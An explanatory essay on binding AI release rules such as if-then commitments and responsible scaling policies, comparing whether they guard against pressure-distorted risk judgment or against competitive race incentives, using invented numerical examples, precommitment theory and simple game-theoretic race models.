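# Why Bind AI Release Decisions in Advance: Degraded Judgment or Race Incentives

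## What are binding release rules, and what two reasons are given for them?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. For each new model, the developer faces a release decision about whether to make it available to customers now or hold it back for more testing or better protections. Developers make similar decisions earlier, about whether to train a more capable model at all and whether to let their own staff use it.

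A binding release rule sets out, before the decision arises, when a developer may train a model, use it internally or release it. Since 2023 several developers have published rules that cover part of these decisions. Most of the rules are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own. They bind roughly as a public promise does, because a company that breaks one loses some of its reputation and some of its staff's trust.

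Supporters give two reasons for binding release rules, each based on a different account of what goes wrong at the moment of release. The first, degraded judgment, is that people under pressure estimate the risk as lower than they would in calm conditions with the same evidence. The second, race incentives, is that people estimate the risk correctly but go ahead anyway, because rivals may go ahead and they would lose too much by waiting.

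### If-then commitments

Most early rules are if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. The level of ability that triggers the requirement is the capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire.

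Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold when it can advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe. In his rough figures, the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a substantial chance means something like more than 10 percent. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. Both safeguards are needed because users can often "jailbreak" a model (get around its refusals with prompts), and anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusal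 training. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not release such a model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development once tests show that the threshold is near.

A year earlier, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) had set out much the same rule. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. It defines a responsible scaling policy as a developer's statement of what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would stop. METR said explicitly that the rule applies to more than the public launch. A developer that could not prevent users from getting help with bioweapons would also have to keep the model from its own staff, and one that could not protect the weights would have to avoid building more models with the same ability.

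The first company policies differed in how tightly they tied risk thresholds to specific responses. Karnofsky compared three of them for the Carnegie Endowment. OpenAI's policy allowed it to release a model only if it scored the model's risk at "medium" or below after safeguards, and to develop a model further only if the risk was "high" or below. Anthropic attached a set of protections to each of a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Google DeepMind listed thresholds and a range of possible protections but planned to match them case by case, so much of the decision would be made only when the need arose.

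It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The ideal test for the weapons example would give determined novices the model and basic equipment, and see whether they succeed more often than a control group without the model. Nobody can run that test, since it would involve making and releasing a weapon. Developers mostly run much easier tests, such as written questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be a good substitute for an expert adviser, but developers learn little when a model does well. In the post announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its own models now pass most of the quick tests. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the biological risk is low, but passing is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still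 ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

### The release decision as a comparison

The choice that a rule constrains comes down, very crudely, to one comparison. Release now if

B > p × H

where B is the benefit to the developer of releasing now instead of waiting, p is its estimate of the probability that the release leads to a catastrophe, and H is the size of the harm if it does. A capability threshold takes the comparison out of the developer's hands in a range of cases: above the threshold and without the safeguards, the answer is to wait, whatever B, p and H look like that week.

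Degraded judgment lowers the developer's estimate of p, even though the evidence is the same as it would have been in a calmer month. Race incentives don't change p, but they can affect B and H. They can affect B because a developer that waits while a rival ships loses customers, staff or investors that it would have kept if everyone had waited. They can affect H because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people with no connection to the company, and the developer may count only its own share. A company without rivals could also ignore other people's losses, but rivalry makes this fault harder to correct, because a developer that counts everyone's losses falls behind one that does not.

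To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the developer has no rival in sight, releasing now is worth 100 units to it, the catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm, and a calm estimate of the catastrophe's probability is 2 percent.

| Situation | Benefit of releasing now | Estimated probability | Harm the developer counts | Expected harm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm estimate, no rival | 100 | 2% | 10,000 | 200 | Wait |
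| Degraded judgment | 100 | 0.5% | 10,000 | 50 | Release |
| Race incentives: waiting costs more | 300 | 2% | 10,000 | 200 | Release |
| Race incentives: others bear three-quarters of the harm | 100 | 2% | 2,500 | 50 | Release |

Dividing either the probability or the harm by four gives the same expected harm, 50. Someone who sees only that the developer released the model cannot tell why, and even someone who knew the developer's figure for expected harm could not tell whether the probability or the harm had shrunk.

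### The same launch under each diagnosis

Suppose a developer plans to launch a new model this week. The model outscores human specialists on written biology questions, but a trial with novices had too few participants to show whether the model helped them. The company's rule requires stronger filters for any model above its biological-weapons threshold, and the filters need another four weeks. A rival has told its customers to expect a new model on Tuesday. On Thursday, the developer's leadership announces that the model is below the threshold and releases it.

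If judgment is degraded, the people deciding on release put the chance of a catastrophe at half a percent, though in January they would have put it at 2 percent given the same results. They spend an hour on sound reasons why written questions overstate a model's practical usefulness, but only a few minutes on why a small trial might miss a real effect. By Thursday they sincerely believe that the model is below the threshold.

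Under race incentives, everybody in the room says 2 percent on Monday and again on Thursday. Their discussion is about the four-week wait. If they wait, customers will build on the rival's model, and they will be adding the filters to a product that fewer people use. Several of them would sign an agreement for both companies to wait, but none is available. The test results are ambiguous enough to allow the announcement, so they make it.

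The announcement is word for word the same in both versions. An investigator would need earlier evidence, such as January's estimate or the meeting minutes, to tell the versions apart.

### What advocates wanted the rules to do

Advocates of these policies have given both reasons from the start, often together and without distinguishing them. The person who posted ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies* to an online forum in 2023 listed several reasons to be enthusiastic, including that commitments and advance planning are good for safety, and that commitments are good for coordination and for helping other labs act well.

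The argument from degraded judgment can be illustrated by Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Precommitments*, an essay on self-binding in general, gives a more everyday example. Mary and Jane both object to factory farming. Mary judges each dish on its merits, while Jane avoids all animal products. Mary rarely has the information she needs, and each exception makes the next one easier to justify, even though her method looks more exact than Jane's. A release committee that decides afresh at every launch faces the same problems.

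The same essay describes a traveler stranded in a desert. A driver who can always detect a lie offers to rescue him in return for $1,000, payable in town. The driver leaves him behind if he will see no reason to pay once he is safe, but rescues him if he keeps his promises. In neither case has the traveler misjudged anything. The commitment is useful because the driver can see it and responds to it, whereas the ropes on the mast would hold Odysseus just as well with no other ship in sight. A release rule that guards against degraded judgment resembles the ropes, while one that addresses race incentives has to work more like the promise.

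Many outsiders read Anthropic's policy as a way to bind the company against its own later judgment, and the company's statements supported that reading. When it introduced the policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that the system implicitly required it to pause training if its models outpaced its safety procedures. It added that the board had to approve any change after consulting the company's Long Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement that welcomed the British government's interest in such policies, called the commitment to pause or delay "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. After Anthropic removed that commitment in 2026, the critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accused the company of breaking promises that people had relied on.

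The degraded-judgment argument for binding release rules rests on a fear of motivated reasoning, in which people argue themselves into the conclusion that suits them. METR wanted a policy to ensure that changes to it would not happen in a rushed or opaque way, a safeguard that makes most sense if one distrusts hurried decisions. A commenter on Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) feared that when it really counted, labs would decide that their rules did not require a pause and would press on because "they're doing everything practical, everything reasonable". Either degraded judgment or race incentives could lead to this, since a company can stretch a rule sincerely or knowingly.

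Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who helped draft its policy, gave a different reason for committing early. He wrote that labs and governments give up possible future value much more readily than value they already hold. This argument for self-binding does not depend on misjudged risk. In the comparison above, B carries more weight as the launch approaches, even if p does not change.

Anthropic's own account of its policy puts less weight on protection against clouded judgment than its readers did. Looking back in February 2026, Anthropic listed four purposes, and protecting the company from its own clouded judgment was not among them. First, the policy was meant to be an internal forcing function, making safeguards a requirement for launching and training models so that a growing organization would work on them urgently. Second, it was meant to start a "race to the top", in which other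 companies adopted similar policies. Third, the thresholds were meant to create agreement about risk, since the company would use what it learned on reaching one to urge other developers and governments to act. Fourth, Anthropic hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time models needed protections that no company could provide alone.

The forcing function comes closest, though it mainly affects preparation. If the filters are ready before the launch, p is actually lower and the hard choice never arises. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) also put urgency first, and treated a higher chance of a pause as the fallback if the protections came too slowly. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and it credits its policy with the classifiers it built to block dangerous requests. That credit is the company's own assessment,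 and nobody can observe what it would have built without the policy.

The other three purposes concern what others do, and they explicitly involve the race between developers. In 2023 Anthropic hoped that competitive incentives would directly encourage work on safety problems. Karnofsky similarly argued, in a piece for the Carnegie Endowment, that if developers can ship powerful models only with strong protections, they will start to compete on protections. By Anthropic's account this partly happened, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting broadly similar frameworks within months. But this approach depends on rivals following, and METR's 2023 page already discussed what happens if cautious developers slow down while others rush forward. METR proposed writing some flexibility into the policies. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial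 opportunities, and thought that regulation would have to follow.

If-then commitments also serve an aim separate from the concerns about degraded judgment and race incentives. They let people who disagree widely about the danger agree on what evidence would justify stopping. Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023) gave this as a main attraction. He would have preferred an immediate global pause, but saw a much broader coalition for pausing under stated conditions. (He disclosed in the same post that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.) The commitments' appeal to people with very different estimates of the danger probably did as much for their early popularity as either concern.

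The right remedy depends on how much degraded judgment and race incentives each explain the Thursday launch. If the cause is degraded judgment, the fault lies inside one company, which can work on it alone, for instance by choosing the tests in a calm month and giving ambiguous results to people with no stake in the launch date. This is worth doing whether or not the rival ships on Tuesday. If the cause is race incentives, a better estimate would only confirm the 2 percent that everyone in the room already accepts. Somebody has to change what a developer loses by waiting, or who pays for the harm, and one developer can do little about either without its rivals or a government.

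## If pressure distorts risk estimates, what does a binding rule repair?

If the leaders behind the Thursday launch had expected their estimate to fall from 2 percent to half a percent, they could have settled part of the decision in January. Economists and philosophers call this self-binding or precommitment, and they developed much of the argument with dieters, drinkers and smokers in mind.

### The self-binding argument

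In January, the leaders foresee that they will underrate the risk by launch week, and they trust their current estimate more. So they restrict what they can do in launch week, knowing the restriction will seem needless to them then. If they expected it to seem sensible, they would have no reason to impose it.

Jon Elster, a social theorist at Columbia University, used Ulysses as his model of self-binding in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). According to the philosopher Bruno Verbeek, Elster defines commitment as acting now to remove some of one's later options without adding any. Elster thinks Ulysses needs the ropes because, on his account, what a person prefers is what she chooses when she has the choice. Since nobody can then choose against her own preference, Ulysses cannot rely on resolve to get home.

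In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) discussed people who decide in the afternoon not to smoke with their evening coffee, knowing that they will want to by then. The smoker's desires are mostly what change, whereas leaders with degraded judgment want the same things throughout, including to avoid catastrophe, but misjudge its probability. Some of Schelling's other cases are closer to degraded judgment. A person who won't get out of bed cannot picture the consequences of being late or judge how much they matter. Success and relief can overstimulate people, so that they focus on a few considerations and miss the rest.

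When two selves want different things, Schelling doubts that there is always a fact about which one is right, and thinks that an outsider who helps one against the other is often just taking sides. If they disagree instead about whether a risk is 2 percent or half a percent, one estimate fits the evidence better, so there is a firmer reason to favor the January estimate. But people also change their beliefs for good reasons. By launch week the team has test results that nobody had in January, and a rule that overrides its bias may also override what it has learned.

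One of the argument's three assumptions is that people can foresee how pressure will bias their judgment. A smoker who has relapsed before can predict this from experience. A developer deciding whether to release its first truly dangerous model has no such experience, and has to guess from smaller launches or from how other organizations behave.

A binding rule also assumes that people write it in better conditions than they apply it, but calm people can still be biased. Schelling notes that he writes about getting up only when he is awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed has no say. He also discusses Captain Ahab, who begs his sailors not to cauterize the stump of his leg, although the burning will save his life. Schelling says he would want the iron in Ahab's place, but he finds his own fearlessness suspicious because nobody is about to burn him. A policy team in January is not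 losing customers by waiting, so it may write a stricter rule than the company has good reason to want. A company could also write a lax rule in the excitement after a successful launch and then find it hard to tighten.

The last assumption is that amending the rule is slow or difficult. The law does little to make it so because, as Schelling points out, nobody can make a legally binding contract with himself, since whoever receives a promise can waive it. A company that answers only to itself for its release policy is in much the same position. Staff, directors and the press can make a departure embarrassing, but beyond that the policy depends on what Chrisoula Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, calls resoluteness, a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with what one prefers at the moment. Andreou examines several arguments that a rational person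 can be resolute. If they succeed, elaborate binding mechanisms may be needlessly roundabout for people who can simply keep to their plans.

### What the rule gains and loses

An invented example shows what a binding rule can repair. A release is worth 10 units, and a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm. The true risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or 28 percent. Waiting loses nothing, though it would if a rival were close behind. Releasing a model with a 2 percent risk gains 10 − 2 = 8 units on average, while releasing one with a 28 percent risk loses 28 − 10 = 18.

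| How the developer decides | If the risk is 2% | If the risk is 28% | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team that sees the true risk | Release: +8 | Wait: 0 | 4 |
| A team that sees a quarter of the true risk | Release: +8 | Release: −18 | −5 |
| Never release | Wait: 0 | Wait: 0 | 0 |
| A rule that follows a test, right 80% of the time | Release 4 times in 5: +6.4 | Release 1 time in 5: −3.6 | 1.4 |

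The biased team sees risks of 0.5 and 7 percent. Its expected harm is therefore 0.5 or 7, both below the benefit of 10, and it releases either model. Under the rule, the developer releases only if the model passes the test. If the test is right with probability a, the rule earns on average

½ × 8a − ½ × 18(1 − a) = 13a − 9

The rule does better than never releasing once its accuracy, a, exceeds 9/13, or about 69 percent. It needs much less accuracy to beat the biased team. Even a coin toss averages −2.5, compared with the team's −5, because it blocks half the releases and the average release does more harm than good.

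The rule removes the effect of bias but discards what the team knows beyond the test result. A team that saw the true risk would have earned 4, which is 2.6 more than it earns under the rule. That difference comes entirely from the team's additional knowledge. If the team knew only the test result, the average risk would be 7.2 percent after a pass and 22.8 percent after a fail. An unbiased team would then release after a pass and wait after a fail, as the rule requires, so it would lose nothing under the rule. The biased team would estimate the risks at 1.8 and 5.7 percent and release both times. The loss from the rule is large when insiders have good evidence that the test misses, such as what an engineer learned from watching the model at work for a month.

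A bias does damage only if it changes the decision. A team that underestimates risk by half puts the dangerous model's risk at 14 percent but still waits and earns the full payoff of 4, so binding that team would make things worse.

Leaders rarely know beforehand how badly their team will misjudge the risk. Let q be the chance that the team estimates the risk at a quarter of its true level, and assume it is otherwise accurate. Leaving the decision to the team then has an expected value of 4 − 9q, which is less than the rule's 1.4 once q exceeds about 29 percent. Leaders can therefore have good reason to bind a team even if they think it will probably judge the risk accurately.

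### Designing a rule against misjudgment

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on teams preparing for AI systems more capable than the people supervising them, and later resigned. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he asks what could keep him doing the right thing even when he is biased, misinformed, manipulated or subtly influenced by the people around him. Choosing whatever seems to have the best consequences does not help if one's "own thinking is corrupt", so he looks for rules that anyone in a similar situation would do well to adopt, and that limit the damage if the person following them is wrong.

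If misjudgment is the problem, the developer should choose the test and its pass mark before anyone knows which models will pass. In the example, the test helps only because the team cannot change it. A biased team that picked the pass mark after seeing the results would pick one that its model met. But developers know less about the technology when they set thresholds early, so they have to choose late enough to understand the tests, but before a launch depends on the results.

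The rule also needs a safety margin. Saunders would not accept benefits of 1.1 times the costs, but he thinks ten times might be enough for someone confident that their estimate isn't wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose the biased team in the example may release a model only if the benefit is at least ten times the harm the team expects. It expects harms of 0.5 and 7, so it releases the safer model, holds back the dangerous one, and earns 4, as much as a team with no bias. But a team that saw the true risk would expect harms of 2 and 28, hold back both models, and earn nothing. A margin of four works for both teams because it exactly offsets the bias.

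A margin on the team's own estimate is weak, however, because people who want to launch and know they must show a ratio of four can talk themselves into a slightly lower estimate. Building the margin into the pass mark is safer. The mark should be strict, because clearing a dangerous model loses 18, while holding back a safer one forgoes only 8. Suppose a stricter mark clears 60 percent of safer models and 5 percent of dangerous ones. The test is now right only 77.5 percent of the time, but the rule yields 1.95 instead of 1.4.

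Someone without a stake in the launch should make the decision, or at least take part in it. Saunders treats this as a minimum. He also doubts that people who have spent a lot of time building a system and making it safe can think critically about its dangers, which would rule out much of the safety team as sole judges. His example is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for scoring its models' risks. By his account, the first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a model scored "Critical", the highest level. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether there might be times when OpenAI would want to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release models at "High" or "Critical" unless OpenAI could bring the risk down, and he gives the company some credit for making it. But the chief executive still had the main say on whether a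 model was safe enough, and could overrule the group that advised on safety.

An outsider escapes much of the pressure but knows less about the model, so this remedy also loses information. Having the team write the case for release and the outsider make the decision could reduce this loss. Saunders proposes something similar, with a written case that treats costs and benefits with equal rigor, including costs to the rest of society, and an independent review to check it for bias. Schelling adds a practical reason for involving others: a vow needs somebody with an interest in enforcing it. Nobody else has a reason to check whether a man keeps a promise to himself to do twenty push-ups before breakfast.

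Amendments should take effect only after a delay. Schelling points to the same device in ordinary law, where legislatures read a bill twice and some offices issue marriage licenses only in the daytime. A delay works against an impulse that passes before the wait is over. Launch pressure can last for months, so a weekend's reflection would do little. But in the Thursday launch, the filters were four weeks from completion. If amendments had taken six weeks to take effect, the leadership would have gained nothing by changing the policy, because the filters would have been ready first.

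Finally, the burden of proof should fall on the case for release, so that the developer waits if the evidence is unclear. In the example, releasing a model without a test result carries an average risk of 15 percent and an expected harm of 15, which is more than the benefit. If fewer than about 31 percent of models were dangerous, the expected harm would be less than the benefit, and releasing without a test would be the better choice. Saunders reaches his stricter view partly because he thinks that, when failures are unrecoverable, people should fear the consequences of acting more than those of holding back.

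Saunders also ranks the evidence of safety a developer might offer. A mathematical proof would be best, but he considers it impossible for AI. Below it he places a solid theory of the kind physicists have for nuclear reactions, a safety argument that the scientific community broadly accepts, and extensive tests that fail to bring out dangerous abilities. He ranks "vibes", people's impressions after limited use, last. He is especially wary of a model whose developers have patched dangerous behavior without understanding its cause, since nobody knows how many similar faults remain.

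Even strong evidence can leave doubts. Saunders considered the first nuclear test, in 1945, acceptable because he believed physicists had shown beyond reasonable doubt that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. A commenter on his post replied that Enrico Fermi and others kept rechecking the calculations up to the day of the test.

### Ambiguous results

A threshold takes the decision away from the team only if everyone can see which side of it a model falls on. If the results are ambiguous, somebody has to interpret them, and the decision again depends on the judgment the rule was supposed to replace. Suppose a share u of test results are ambiguous, equally often for safer and dangerous models, and the biased team counts them all as passes. The rule then averages 1.4 − 6.4u, which is worse than never releasing once more than about 22 percent of results are ambiguous. If ambiguous results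 count as fails, the average shrinks but never falls below zero.

Unclear test results are probably common, as Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests suggest, so counting each one as a fail would hold back many models, some of them harmless. Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy, expects a long period in which a developer can neither make a good case that the risk is low nor persuade others that it is high. A rule that requires developers to show that risk is low before release would still settle the decision during that period, but they might have to wait years, and few companies would accept that without outside pressure.

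### When the rule requires the wrong act

Even a clear rule can require the wrong action. Schelling imagines a smoker who has arranged to forfeit money whenever someone catches him smoking. Later he learns that he is terminally ill, or that researchers have found him immune to the hazards of tobacco. He now has a good reason to smoke, but he designed the arrangement so that he couldn't get out of it. The same problem arises in an emergency, when someone who asked the authorities to revoke his license urgently needs to drive. Schelling proposes including a way out that people cannot abuse, though he does not claim to know how to design one.

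Karnofsky now thinks that good commitments are harder to write than he had believed. A commitment based on correct predictions makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later, but one based on bad predictions makes it harder to do the right thing. AI changes quickly enough that bad predictions are likely. He gives the example of Anthropic, whose security standard led it to concentrate on the theft of model weights, and particularly on limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky considers those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that they drew effort away from many small improvements to general security. He also expects people who find a requirement unreasonable to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. A rule that attaches severe consequences to a bad test result can even influence how people interpret the result.

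Karnofsky applies the same doubt to stopping altogether. He can imagine circumstances in which a company should pause on its own, but he has very low confidence that anyone can define them precisely in advance, because so much would depend on the politics of the moment and on whom the evidence would convince. He is defending changes he pushed for, but the difficulty he describes is real.

The usual reply is that a flexible policy allows motivated reasoning. A team that wants to launch will conclude that circumstances have changed, or that its effort would do more good elsewhere. Karnofsky accepts this worry as fair, but thinks rigid rules have drawbacks that their proponents overlook.

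Applied to the worked example, Karnofsky's argument is that the test is less accurate than the rule's writers supposed. If its accuracy is below 69 percent, a developer would do better never to release than to follow it. But even a coin toss would do better than a team that sees only a quarter of the risk, so an inaccurate test is not by itself a reason to trust the team. Flexibility is better only if the team's judgment is fairly good, so the disagreement depends on the size of the bias, which neither side has measured. Karnofsky's examples also count more against rules that prescribe particular safeguards than against rules about who decides and how soon an amendment takes effect. A company can require an independent decision and a six-week delay on amendments without predicting anything about next year's models.

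### Who asks for the rule

A team that does not notice its bias will not ask for protection from it. This objection is harder to answer when the team misjudges the risk than when it is tempted to ignore it. A smoker who breaks his resolution knows he is doing so, but a team that sincerely puts the risk at half a percent sees nothing to guard against. Saunders thinks this kind of error is the main danger, and expects the first AI catastrophe to happen because someone miscalculated the risk or did not believe in it, rather than because someone calculated it correctly and ignored it. This is the forecast of one former employee who had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership, and he offers no count of misjudged releases to support it.

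Even leaders who distrust their own judgment under pressure may never write a binding release rule. Andreou notes that a suitable commitment device can be hard to find, and that people who are seriously worried about their procrastination may also put off looking for one. So a developer without such a rule may still be sincere about safety. It may have put off choosing tests and finding an independent judge until the next launch was too close.

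However, someone else can impose the rule, and in politics this may be the usual case. *Ulysses Unbound* describes a tradition of treating constitutions as a people's protection against its own predictable tendency to decide unwisely. Spinoza compared constitutions with individual precommitment, and pointed to the Persians, who worshipped their kings as gods but gave them no power to repeal established laws. In the book's preface, Elster (2000) writes that he had moved away from this view. The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip had told him that in politics people only ever try to bind others, never themselves. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitution-making is essentially self-binding. He points out that even Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

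Release policies often work the same way. Safety staff may write most of a rule that executives and product teams feel pressure to break, and the leaders who adopt it bind successors who had no part in writing it. The people under pressure then don't have to recognize their own bias, as long as someone with enough authority recognizes it for them. But an executive who never agreed that his judgment needed correcting has little reason to stick to the rule. If he also controls the amendment procedure, he can repeal it as soon as it delays a launch.

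## If developers see the risk and race anyway, what can one developer's rule change?

In the second version of the Thursday launch, the leaders judge the risk correctly but release because a rival is about to, so a rule adopted in January would have no error in judgment to correct. In January they could have foreseen the rival's launch and their own response, and they would have approved of that response. Whether a rule helps them depends on how the rival and others respond to it.

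### Three versions of the race

Suppose two developers each have a model nearly ready and can either hold it until the safeguards are finished or release it early. The payoffs below are invented and already include a correct estimate of the risk, so a developer that picks the higher number is not mistaken about the danger. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the developer considering a rule, and the second is its rival's.

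The first game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by releasing whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual restraint.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| Developer releases | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds, the developer gets 8 by releasing and 6 by holding. If the rival releases, the developer gets 2 by releasing and 0 by holding. Releasing is worth 2 more either way, so both release and get 2 each, although they would get 6 each if both held.

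Suppose the developer binds itself to hold, and the rival fully believes it. The rival gets 6 if it also holds and 8 if it releases, so it releases, and the developer's payoff falls from 2 to 0. Making the rule more credible doesn't help, because it only makes the rival more certain of getting 8. Unlike leaders who fear their own bias, leaders who work this out in January will refuse to bind themselves, however calm they are.

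The second game changes only the payoff for releasing while the other developer holds, which falls from 8 to 5, perhaps because customers distrust a company that skips protections its competitor is waiting for. This makes it an assurance game, in which each developer prefers to hold if it expects the other to hold.

| Assurance game | Rival holds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
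| Developer releases | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two developers that both want restraint can still both release, because each fears the other will. In a simple example, each developer gets 6 points if both hold, 2 if both release, 5 if it alone releases, and 0 if it alone holds. A developer that thinks its rival will hold with probability x can expect 6x points from holding and 5x + 2(1 − x), or 3x + 2, from releasing. Holding is better only if x is above two-thirds. If both developers put the probability at 60 percent, they both release.

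Here one developer's credible rule is enough to get both developers to hold. Once the developer has bound itself, the rival gets 6 by holding and 5 by releasing, so it holds too. The developer then gets 6 instead of the 2 it would get if both released. The rival will hold only if it thinks the rule has more than a two-thirds chance of surviving until the launch, and a policy that the company can rewrite quickly may not give it that much confidence. But the developer has little reason to rewrite the policy if it expects the rival to hold, because releasing would reduce its own payoff from 6 to 5.

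In the third game, the developer has the same payoffs as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the rival gets 7 when both release. The rival might have this payoff because it expects to win an open race or cares less about an accident.

| Determined rival | Rival holds | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| Developer releases | 8, 0 | 2, 7 |

The rival releases no matter what the developer does, so a rule again lowers the developer's payoff from 2 to 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides would sign an enforceable agreement to hold, since each would get 6 instead of 2. The determined rival would refuse that agreement because it would get 6 instead of 7. Only something that changed its payoffs, such as a penalty, would persuade it to hold.

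Self-binding can therefore help even when developers see the risk correctly. They see it equally well in all three games, but a developer that adopts the rule gains 4 in one game and loses 2 in each of the others. The rule works if the rival gets less than 6 by releasing alone.

A developer will rarely know that number. Suppose both would release without a rule, and the developer thinks there is a chance r that the rival would match its restraint. Binding itself then yields 6r on average, compared with 2 without a rule, so the rule is worth adopting if r is above one-third, even if the developer expects it to fail more often than not. People who agree about the danger can still disagree about unilateral rules because they disagree about r. Karnofsky, for one, denies that the present race is a prisoner's dilemma.

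These payoffs also cover only the two developers. If one holds and the other releases, the public faces one hastily released model instead of two. Outsiders may therefore want a developer to bind itself even in the prisoner's dilemma, where it has good reason to refuse.

### When others act on what they expect

In the assurance game, the developer does not want to break its rule if the rival holds. Suppose instead that the rival would get only 5 for releasing alone, while the developer would still get 8. Without a rule, the rival knows that the developer will release, so it releases too, and each gets 2. If the developer is bound to hold, the rival holds, and each gets 6. But once the rival has passed up its launch date, the developer would prefer to release and get 8. A rival that foresees this will not rely on a promise. To get 6, the developer has to make its rule hard to repeal, even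 though its judgment will be sound when it wants to repeal it.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, show that a government policymaker can do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a fixed rule, even with an agreed objective and knowledge of the timing and size of every action's effects. They contrast this with Milton Friedman's earlier argument for rules, which relied on policymakers not knowing those effects. In their account, the problem arises because people base their current decisions partly on what they expect the policymaker to do later. The background paper for the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics describes this problem of time consistency as their key insight.

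Their simplest example is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built there, but if houses are already standing, it will want to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government then builds the levees. If people knew the government would never protect the houses, they would live elsewhere. Patents pose a similar problem. Once somebody has invented a product, letting everyone copy it is the efficient policy, but inventors who expected that would have put less into inventing.

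In the two-period version of the argument, the policymaker chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends on both policies. If S measures how well things turn out, the best plan made at the start chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The first two terms are the second policy's effects within the second period. The last term is its effect on people's earlier decisions, which they made while expecting it. A policymaker who decides afresh in the second period drops the last term because those decisions, x₁, have already been made. The two approaches agree only if the earlier decisions did not depend on the later policy or did not affect the outcome.

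Kydland and Prescott's main application is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only if inflation is higher than people expect. A government that decides its policy each time is therefore tempted to create extra inflation. People come to expect this, so inflation rises but unemployment stays at its natural rate. A government that had to keep prices stable would have lower inflation and no higher unemployment. They stress that the discretionary policymaker takes the whole future into account, so it isn't short-sighted. But nothing makes later policymakers consider how expectations of their choices affected people earlier.

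An AI developer's rule could work in the same way if people outside the release meeting act on what they expect the developer to do. Customers are perhaps the closest parallel to the builders on the flood plain. Businesses that expect the developer to launch on schedule whatever its tests show will plan their products around the date, so a delay would let them down. If they had expected the developer to wait for its safeguards, they would have allowed for a delay, and waiting would harm the developer less. The rule can therefore be easier to keep if people believe the developer will keep it. But customers who need a model by a fixed date may go to the rival.

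Staff are more like the inventors. An engineer deciding whether to spend a year on better filters will want to know whether the company would delay a launch until they were ready. If she expects it to launch regardless, she may work on something else, and the filters will not be ready when the company decides whether to release. A credible rule would also attract people who want to work for a careful company, though it might put off others who want their work released quickly.

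The rule's effects on investors and governments could be helpful or harmful. Investors who expect delays might offer less money, which matters a great deal in an expensive race. Those who still invest would know to expect delays, so they should press less for an early launch. A government might take one company's rule as proof that the requirement is practical and impose it on every developer. Or it might conclude that companies are restraining themselves and no law is necessary, which would be better for the developer than for the public.

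These responses could make a rule worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer gets 0 if it holds back while its rival releases, and 2 if both release. If better staff, more patient investors or more loyal customers were worth more than 2 to a developer with a binding rule, it would gain from the rule even if its rival behaved no differently. But this argument relies on an analogy with Kydland and Prescott's model, in which the public can at least partly predict what the policymaker will do. Outsiders often cannot see a developer's test results or tell whether it has kept its rule.

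### What formal race models add

The games above treat safety as all or nothing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each team decide how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, then succeeds with probability s or causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster. Every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, so the model includes race incentives but not degraded judgment.

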